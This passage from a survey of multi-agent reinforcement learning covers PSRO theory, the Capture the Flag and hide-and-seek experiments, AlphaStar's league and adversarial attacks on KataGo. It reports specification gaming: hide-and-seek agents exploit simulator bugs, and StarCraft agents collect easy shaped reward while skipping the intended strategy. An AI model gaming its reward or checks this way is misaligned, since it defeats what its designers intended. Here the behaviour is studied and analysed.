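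The proof that long cycles exist assumes that each player can signal an identity number through its early moves while either side can still win. Two strategies can then look up their numbers in an agreed table of winners, and the one listed as the loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one huge cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies. In Go, each player can fill half the board in any order, which is enough for a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play Go this way, and the proof does not establish at what level of skill the cycles are longest.

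For that, the researchers turned to experiments. In eight small board games, they generated up to 2,000 programs per game that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium among all the programs, set aside those in it as the strongest cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means that many strategies are needed to keep one another in check. They also analysed StarCraft II and several games that they did not expect to fit:

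| Game | Strategies compared | Where cycling is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (normal and reversed), Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards | Search programs | At middling skill |
| StarCraft II | 900 agents from AlphaStar's training | At middling skill |
| Colonel Blotto | About 1,000 ways to divide the coins | Among the strongest strategies |
| Kuhn poker, a three-card game | 64 policies | Similar to Blotto |
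| Disc game | 1,000 random points | Everywhere |
| Game based only on Elo ratings | 1,000 random ratings | Nowhere |

The StarCraft II result is weaker than it looks. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat its earlier ones, which makes the early agents look designed to lose, so the shape partly reflects how AlphaStar trained. The board games were also very small, and Kuhn poker is too simple to settle whether full poker, a game people enjoy, has the same structure.

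Data from human players partly addresses this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analyses games from two online chess sites and finds the same shape, and *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. The hypothesis now has decent support for board games but much less for games with hidden information.

### How large a population needs to be

For games shaped like a spinning top, Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if a training population contains a whole cluster, any new agent that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. If the population covers only part of the cluster, the new agent may just be exploiting the styles that happen to be present.

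They tested this by repeatedly replacing the oldest agent in a population with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. In the board games, small populations improved for a while and then cycled, but almost all populations above a critical size, which varied between games, reached the strongest strategies. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a single agent was enough in the Elo game. For the human chess data, where clusters were never much larger than 50, a population of 50 was enough.

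Designers usually can't calculate the right population size in advance because they would have to search the whole game. The theory also suggests why human knowledge helps. An agent that begins by imitating people, or that uses search to choose its moves, starts above the widest part of the spinning top and has fewer styles to cover, so human data can partly replace a larger population.

### What survives when best responses are approximate

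The guarantee for PSRO holds in finite two-player zero-sum games, provided that the score table is accurate and each new policy is a true best response. Training a neural network yields only an approximate best response. If training always finds a response within ε of the best, and the algorithm stops when a new policy gains less than δ, then no opponent can gain more than ε + δ against the final mixture. In a large game, however, nobody knows ε, so PSRO may stop because training missed a winning strategy rather than because none exists.

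Improvement during training isn't steady either. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), PSRO's exploitability in a small poker game rose and fell as training added new policies, while a modified version improved much more smoothly. The population results have a similar weakness because they assume a procedure that finds an agent able to beat the current population. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may find one that does this but is easy for other agents to exploit.

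Recent theory has improved how PSRO weights its policies. Practical versions often adjust the mixture gradually instead of solving for an equilibrium each time, and an earlier method reset all the weights to be equal whenever a new policy was added. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one would have had 3, it gets half of the play, whereas a reset would give each policy a third.

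With k policies and T rounds of learning, exploitability provably falls at least as fast as √(k/T), up to a constant, compared with √(k ln k / T) for the older method. The proof requires exact scores and a limit on the share of the mixture that new policies can take. It also covers only opponents that the algorithm has already discovered, so it guarantees nothing against a strategy that training has missed.

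A large experiment raises the question of whether populations are necessary. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, such as Liar's Dice and a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. PSRO mostly did badly, and a neural version of fictitious play usually did worse than ordinary self-play with well-tuned standard algorithms.

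Those standard algorithms limit the size of each update and reward the policy for staying somewhat random. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that mostly played rock would shift a little towards paper instead of switching completely, and the reward for randomness would pull it back towards the equal mixture. PSRO requires a full reinforcement-learning run for every policy it adds.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that this is conclusive. Four of their five games were quite similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training.

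## Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek: skills that emerge from team competition

Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a 3D video game, so researchers have to judge a population by how well its agents play. DeepMind tried this with Capture the Flag, a team game in the 1999 first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents at once in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). The agents learned only from games with and against one another.

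Each team has a flag at its base. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it home while its own team's flag is there. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents played in teams of two, saw only a first-person image of 84 × 84 pixels and had no way to communicate outside the game. A program generated many maps, so memorising one layout did not help.

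### Evolving the rewards

For each training game, the matchmaking program picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. An agent that the first would beat five times in six was only about a seventh as likely to be picked as one of equal strength. As an agent improved, it therefore played with and against stronger ones.

The reward was the harder problem, because a game lasts 4,500 steps and produces one result at the end, which gives little information about which actions helped. Agents that trained by self-play on that result alone learned nothing. Quake also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and each agent had its own table of weights **w** that assigned a reward to each kind. If ρₜ is the event at step t, the agent's reward was rₜ = **w**(ρₜ).

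Reinforcement learning continually adjusted each agent's network to earn more of the agent's own reward, while population-based training adjusted the reward weights more slowly, by comparing agents' chances of winning. When one agent was clearly weaker than another, it copied the stronger agent's network and reward weights, and each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The agent played at least 1,000 games before population-based training could change it again. If a higher reward for tagging led to more wins, that reward would spread through the population.

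Evolving the reward weights replaced most of the usual hand-tuning. Jaderberg and colleagues still chose whether each event's weight started positive or negative, and evolution changed the weights by 20% at a time, which could alter their size but never their sign. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled.

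Early in training, the agents discovered that they could wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they often followed their teammates. They later mostly stopped doing this, and towards the end they defended their own base more.

One part of the network updated its memory at every step, 15 times a second, and another updated only every 5 to 19 steps. Training discouraged the fast part from differing too much from the slow part's predictions, which encouraged the agent to use its memory and act consistently over longer periods.

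### Results with and against people

Each agent trained for about 450,000 games. In a tournament with 40 experienced video game players, on maps that neither side had seen, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. A person beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and the chance of winning was about 5%.

Part of this advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags succeeded, compared with 48% of people's. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also reported that strong human players still won only 21% of games against new agents trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates.

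Two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of the original agents. On one complicated map, the testers began to win consistently after six hours of practice. They had drawn a map of the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The agents' strategy worked on unfamiliar maps, but they could not change it when the testers worked out how to beat it.

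The researchers also removed parts of the training method to see what each contributed. One test used "fetch", a version of the game with two teammates and no opponents. Each agent below the scripted bot adds one component to the agent above it, except for the last, which has the complete design but trained only on fetch:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 14 |
| Self-play with Quake's standard points | 9 |
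| Population instead of self-play | 14 |
| Evolved rewards | 23 |
| Two-speed network | 37 |
| Complete design, trained on fetch | 44 |

Most of the improvement came from the rewards and the network, though the population also helped. These contributions are not entirely separate, because the rewards needed a population to evolve in. The complete agent also reached 84% of the specialist's score in Fetch, a game it had never played, so competition had taught it to cooperate and find its way around. But Fetch is an easy test of transfer because it is Capture the Flag without opponents.

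### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The designers of Capture the Flag had already decided that flags and tags mattered. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment tested whether competition could lead agents to use objects they were not directly rewarded for using. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Agents can grab these objects and lock them in place, and the opposing team cannot unlock them.

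A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders receive 1 at each step when all of them are out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the strategies appeared in this order:

| New strategy | Approximate games played |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
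| Hiders build forts from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| Seekers push ramps against the forts and climb in | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it around | 390 million |
| Hiders lock the boxes before the seekers can move | 458 million |

The scoring shows how one strategy makes another worth learning. Before the hiders build forts, a seeker gains little by moving a ramp. Once the hiders stay in a sealed fort, the seekers score −144 over the remaining 144 steps. If a seeker instead takes 50 steps to climb in with a ramp and then keeps a hider in sight, its team scores −50 + 94 = 44. Using the ramp now gains the seekers 188 points. The hiders' strategy created this incentive without any change to the rules, which makes it a challenge in the manifesto's sense.

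The agents still had to find each strategy by trial and error, which took a huge amount of play. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and the whole sequence took less than five days. OpenAI found that when each network update used too little data, agents never learned to defend against ramps in the time allowed.

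### Exploits of the physics engine

The fifth strategy, "box surfing", surprised the researchers most. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* explains that the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they were not on the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore grab the box and take it along as it moved.

OpenAI listed three other exploits, which Packt Hub reprinted. Some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Others forced ramps out through the arena's walls to get rid of them. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air.

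These are examples of specification gaming. The researchers wanted agents to find uses for objects in a realistic world, but the reward depended only on who could see whom. A seeker that flies over a wall because of a simulator error therefore scores as much as one that climbs over it. The same training produced both the exploits and the forts. Box surfing is a borderline case, because OpenAI presented it both as an exploit and as one of the six strategies.

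Competition corrects some exploits. Hiders learned to stop seekers from box surfing because it made the hiders lose points. Competition did not reliably stop hiders from running away, so the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. An opponent has a reason to counter only behavior that makes it lose, whether or not the designers object to that behavior.

### How much the designers supplied

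An obvious objection is that the designers had laid out the sequence in advance. They provided boxes that could block a doorway, ramps that could reach the top of a box and a lock that could stop an opponent from using either. The agents found combinations that these tools already allowed. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work after the successes in StarCraft and the battle game Dota 2.

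The objection is strongest for the first four strategies, which did not surprise the researchers. They thought training was probably complete at that point. Box surfing and the defence against it are better evidence of discovery, since OpenAI did not know that its environment allowed them. But even box surfing depended on a ramp and a box that the designers had provided, and on a quirk they had introduced by accident. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* acknowledges that the environment has a limited set of strategies and that agents would probably not develop any beyond the sixth.

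The results also depended on less obvious design choices. Agents went through fewer stages when the researchers varied the environment less from game to game. Ingmar Kanitscheider, who had worked on the original experiment, and Edwards called the search for suitable conditions "time-consuming and laborious" in *AutoDIME* (2022). When they enlarged a simpler version of the arena from 6 to 9 metres and doubled the length of each game, seekers learned to use ramps in only 60% of training runs, and hiders learned to take the ramps away in only 25%. In a larger arena, an agent is less likely to move a ramp to a useful place by chance.

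They then trained a "teacher" program to choose where the boxes and the ramp started. In one version, two networks predicted the agents' future rewards, and the teacher earned more reward for starting positions that made the two predictions differ more. A large difference, such as predictions of 20 and 60 for the same situation, suggests that the agents still have something to learn there. If both networks predict 40, the agents have probably finished learning.

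With this teacher, seekers learned to use ramps in every run, and hiders learned the defence in 89% of them. With a teacher that looked for errors in a single network's predictions, the agents learned both skills in every run. In a separate maze task, however, that teacher was easily distracted by randomness, which causes prediction errors however long the agents train. A program could take over part of the designers' work, but people still had to supply the objects and the rules. The results were worse when the teacher also controlled the agents' starting positions.

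### Does the tool use carry over to other tasks?

OpenAI compared competition with curiosity-driven exploration, in which agents had no opponents and were rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the reward depended only on the positions of boxes, the agents moved boxes without apparent purpose. When it depended on everything an agent could observe, they interacted with the boxes even less meaningfully. OpenAI concluded that competition was a more promising way to learn skills that matter to people as environments grow. That fits the earlier Clamity results, but the hide-and-seek judgement rested partly on whether the behaviour looked sensible to a human observer.

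The researchers therefore also gave the agents five new tasks. Each network trained further on a task, and the team compared it with one that had first trained on curiosity and one that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did better than both on three of the tasks:

- finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an order that the agent had to discover
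- moving boxes to marked positions

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curiosity-trained agents at counting objects that had moved out of sight. They also learned the fifth task, building a shelter around an object, slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training, even though they had built forts in millions of games. OpenAI suggested that the networks had stored their skills in a tangled form that was hard to adapt, and expected more varied environments to help.

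Whether this counts as "tool use" depends on the definition. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes three levels of tool use from cognitive science. Assistive use is passive, like walking under a shelter in the rain. Arbitrary use requires active handling, like driving a car. Free use also requires understanding the situation and choosing a suitable tool, as in cooking a new dish. The seekers' use of ramps clearly reaches the level of arbitrary use. The shelter result is evidence against free use, although the agents had only limited training on the new task.

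Animal researchers test this more strictly. In the trap-tube task, an animal has to use a stick to get food out of a tube without pushing the food into a trap. The researchers then change the tube to find out whether the animal understands the trap or has only learned a sequence of movements. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (2019) proposed using such variations to test learning agents. A comparable test in hide-and-seek might give a seeker a plank instead of a ramp, or put an open door beside the wall.

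The ramp use can fairly be called emergent, since no reward was tied to ramps, but the evidence for general tool use is weak. Training on varied maps in Capture the Flag did produce agents that could play on new maps, which suggests that skills carry over most easily when new situations differ in the same ways that training situations did. DeepMind's XLand team later tested this more broadly by keeping versions of both games out of training.

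## The AlphaStar league: agents trained to find one another's weaknesses

Two professional testers needed six hours of practice to start beating DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents consistently. In AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind used other agents to look for such weaknesses throughout training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call this arrangement a league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). A few main agents try to beat every opponent, while "exploiters" look for ways to beat the other agents.

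### Why self-play struggles in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. They gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and research technology in real time. A player loses when it has no buildings left. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is planning.

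A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices for each. The reward for winning comes only at the end, so an agent that experiments at random will almost never discover a new strategy. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will handle aircraft badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them. It would have to make a precise series of choices over thousands of steps to discover that aircraft can win.

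StarCraft also has many cycles. In DeepMind's example, three Protoss units work like rock, paper and scissors. Flying Void Rays beat Immortals, which cannot shoot upwards. Immortals beat Stalkers, and Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays. A self-play agent may go round such a cycle. It may also drop a good strategy just because another one improves faster, and the neglected strategy then gets less practice and looks even worse. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against all its past versions, was not enough to produce strong players.

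DeepMind started each agent in the league as a copy of a network that had learned to imitate human players, rather than from random play. Before any league training, that network already played better than 84% of the people on StarCraft's official ranking.

### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve agents trained at a time, four for each race. The program regularly saved a frozen copy of each one, which stayed in the league as an opponent but no longer learned. Over 44 days the league grew to almost 900 players in this way. The agents had three roles:

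| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or past ones in half of games while the exploiter wins less than 20% | All past players |
| When the program saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
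| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies |

For example, a main exploiter might discover an early attack that the main agents can't stop. Once the exploiter wins more than 70% of its games, the program freezes a copy and resets the original, which must then find a weakness from scratch. The frozen copy stays in the league, so the main agents keep facing the attack until they learn to defend against it. League exploiters do the same for weaknesses shared by all players in the league.

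An exploiter can do its job even if most of the league could beat it. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by specialising in one strategy instead of trying to win against everybody. The league differs from self-play mainly in giving agents different aims. It resembles PSRO, which repeatedly adds an approximate best response to a population, but PSRO has no separate roles.

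### Choosing which opponents to practise against

To avoid wasting games on past players that an agent already beats, the league used prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the agent's probability of beating opponent B, the agent meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x) / Σ f(x′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents and x′ is the agent's probability of beating each of them. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ. An opponent that always loses gets a weight of 0, and a higher p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents.

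Suppose there are three past players, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4, so the hardest opponent gets 0.8 / 1.4 = 57% of the games. Other weightings divide the games differently:

| Agent's win rate | Equal chances | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
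| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last weighting favours opponents about as strong as the agent itself. The league used it for main exploiters and for struggling main agents, since an agent learns little from an opponent that always beats it.

Focusing on hard opponents matters most when few opponents can exploit an agent's weakness. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 90% of the time but always loses to one exploiter. Its average win rate is about 89%, so it looks strong, and if opponents were chosen with equal probability, it would meet the exploiter in only 1% of games. With p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the other 99 players have a combined weight of 0.99, so the agent meets the exploiter in about half of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this weighting as an approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average.

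### Grandmaster on Battle.net

In 2019 AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft's online service, under anonymous account names against people who had agreed to take part. The service chose the opponents and the maps, but AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven maps in use that it had trained on. The final Protoss agent won 25 of its 30 games, and the Terran and Zerg agents each won 18 of 30. All three reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, and on average they placed above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Versions from the 27th day of training had already been in the top 0.5%.

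Whether these games were fair depends partly on how fast the agent could act. In December 2018 an earlier version won all ten games in two series against the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. That version did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had looser limits on how often it could act. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race. An early prototype that did have to move the camera later lost a game to Komincz.

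For the 2019 games, DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera and allowed it at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Depending on its race, it averaged between 183 and 211 effective actions a minute, slightly more than human players, who averaged 165 to 205, but its peak rates were much lower than theirs. Vinyals and colleagues accept that such counts are hard to compare, because a computer can carry out a series of different actions very precisely. Wünsch said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, though he is not an independent judge, because he advised the team and co-authored the paper.

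Experiments with other limits on how fast AlphaStar could act suggest that speed was not the main source of its strength. Halving the limit lowered an agent's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. Agents without a limit may have spent their training refining the details of combat instead of learning different strategies. These agents played only against other programs, though, so the experiments don't show how much extra speed would have helped against people.

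A more important gap is that people had little chance to study AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it in repeated play. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that some Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily in the published games with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", in which a player builds armed towers beside the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, so it was slow to detect what its opponent was doing.

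DeepMind had tried to check for such weaknesses during training by testing the main agents against 17 agents kept out of the league. Each of the 17 followed a hand-picked strategy, such as the cannon rush, and the main agents beat a growing share of them. Learning to beat another program's version of a strategy evidently did not guarantee success against a skilled person who used it.

### What the exploiters added

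DeepMind measured the contribution of each part of the method in a smaller experiment, with one map, only Protoss players and 10 billion training steps. It rated agents on an Elo scale, on which a program that never acts scores 0. It also found the past version that did best against each agent and recorded the agent's win rate in that match-up, averaged over training:

| Opponents during training | Elo | Win rate against the hardest past version |
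|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions by difficulty (prioritised) | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play learned quickly but forgot a lot. On average, at least one earlier version would have beaten the current agent more than half the time. Mixing in past opponents fixed this without slowing learning. It raised Elo by only 21 points over self-play alone, so most of the benefit doesn't show up in the rating.

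Exploiters made a bigger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues by letting each play its best mixture of agents, as Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed. The score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both types. However, the test opponents in the Elo comparison included early exploiters from the full league, which probably favoured agents that had practised against exploiters.

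In the full league, DeepMind found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, counting only win rates of 70% or more. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, which kept improving, with newer ones consistently beating older ones.

### How much depended on human games

The imitation network learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ranking, and then from 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Human games also influenced the reinforcement learning that followed, in two ways:

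- Agents received a penalty when the probabilities of their actions moved away from those of the imitation network.
- In part of their training, main agents received extra reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game. The program described the strategy by the first 20 buildings and units that the player made and by everything the player had built by the end.

DeepMind tested these uses of human data in the same small experiment:

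| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent ended up far below StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when the agent was free to abandon the human play it had copied. Penalizing it for departing from that play added another 380 points, so human games mattered more as a continuing guide to which strategies were worth trying than as a head start.

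AlphaStar's reliance on human games considerably weakens the case for it as a self-generated curriculum. DeepMind describes the league's training as fully automated, which is true once training begins, but also says there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge. In the manifesto's account, rivals lead an agent into new situations and so replace deliberate exploration. In StarCraft, rivals didn't do this well enough for the agent to learn even basic play. The exploiters also depended on human games, because each reset returned them to the network trained to imitate human players.

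The league still took AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to the top 0.15%, and the professional player Diego Schwimer found its style so unusual that he wondered how much of the game people had explored. The experiment without human data was also short. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each main agent in the full league produced about 86 frozen copies, which at 2 billion steps each makes its training about 17 times as long as that experiment. A longer run from scratch might have done better, but AlphaStar provides no evidence that it would.

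### Later StarCraft leagues

In *TStarBot-X*, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar for Zerg players on a single map. Their program ran 6,300 games at once, compared with AlphaStar's 192,000. They first copied AlphaStar's roles, with one main agent and two exploiters of each type. The main agent kept improving, but within five days the strategies in the league had become much less varied, which is a serious problem because exploiters that play alike can't expose many different weaknesses.

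The researchers restored variety mainly by using human games more deliberately. They divided the recordings into six sets, each featuring particular units or strategies, and trained a separate imitation network on each. Some exploiters then started from these specialist networks, and others from old agents. The team also wrote rules for a few critical situations and trained the main agent to follow them. The resulting agent beat a good amateur 5–0 and two stronger ones 5–0 and 4–1, although it did not have to use a camera and the two stronger players specialised in other races.

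Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found another weakness in the design in 2023. When they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. DeepMind had also seen its main exploiters become less successful, and had taken it as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. The newer result suggests that the decline was at least partly because an exploiter that starts again from human imitation and searches freely may no longer find the weaknesses that remain as the main agent improves.

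The researchers gave most exploiters a particular strategy to practise until the next reset. Some started from the latest main agent and refined a strategy it already won with often. Others started from the imitation network and practised a strategy that the main agent carried out poorly. At first, the extra reward for following a strategy led to specification gaming, because agents collected easy reward by building the strategy's common units and skipped the critical ones. The researchers then made the reward stop at the first mistake.

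They also trained agents to predict what the opponent had hidden, and rewarded them for scouting that made these predictions more accurate. The final agent, called ROA-Star, played longer series against professionals than AlphaStar had, all of them between Protoss players:

| Opponent | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's result |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 wins, 2 losses |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 wins, 10 losses |
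| Cyan | 25 | 12 wins, 8 losses |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 wins, 10 losses |

The 20-game series gave opponents time to adapt, which partly fills the gap that DeepMind left. The agent won 35 of 65 games, a record better described as professional level than as superhuman, the term Huang and colleagues use.

### KataGo: superhuman play with a simple weakness

The Go program KataGo shows what can happen without exploiters. David Wu released it in 2019, and it learns from self-play using a more efficient version of AlphaZero's method. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that he named it after *kata*, the movement sequences that martial artists practise alone. KataGo is far stronger than any person in normal play. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat it two games to one in 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, reports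 an estimate that this handicap is worth about 18 points.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It closely resembled one of AlphaStar's main exploiters, except that its opponent was frozen and could not learn to defend itself. The adversary began with a random network and played against successively stronger versions of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.

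The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. When the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, and this exposed a much deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary formed a group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

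This "cyclic" adversary took about 14% as much compute to train as KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary was a poor Go player. It beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts that cycles become less important among very strong players. The result and the hypothesis could both be right if KataGo was further from perfect play than its average results made it look.

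People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have used the attack against several other Go programs. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the team's later work, says human amateurs can beat supposedly superhuman programs this way.

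### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The improved KataGo became almost immune to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

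Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo until it could handle the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which mostly processes nearby points together, with a transformer, which can compare all parts of the board directly. They trained this program through self-play and estimated that it played as well as the best humans.

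Each defended program remained vulnerable to new attacks:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
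| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and expects to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. He suggested that the network had not learned when the rule matters because it so rarely does.

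The defences did make attacks harder. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the retrained cyclic attack on the December 2023 version won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 65% at 4,096. The new attack on the program from the nine rounds also stopped improving before it could beat deeper search. But a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks, and people saw all the variations as about equally easy to defend against.

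The transformer result rules out KataGo's type of network as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, because an agent that plays only itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails elsewhere. KataGo's developer similarly commented that rings are rare in self-play, so training includes too few for the network to learn how they differ from ordinary groups.

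Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are so many possible variations that the network can handle most of them and still fail on a particular one. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo has since adopted transformers, which make fewer errors in complicated fights. The new design alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested also lost to cyclic attacks.

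### Would exploiters have closed the gap?

A league would very probably have found the first cyclic attack. The adversary that discovered it used much the same method as a main exploiter, and prioritised fictitious self-play would then have made KataGo practise against that adversary until KataGo stopped losing. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest population methods such as PSRO as possible remedies, but neither team tested one on Go.

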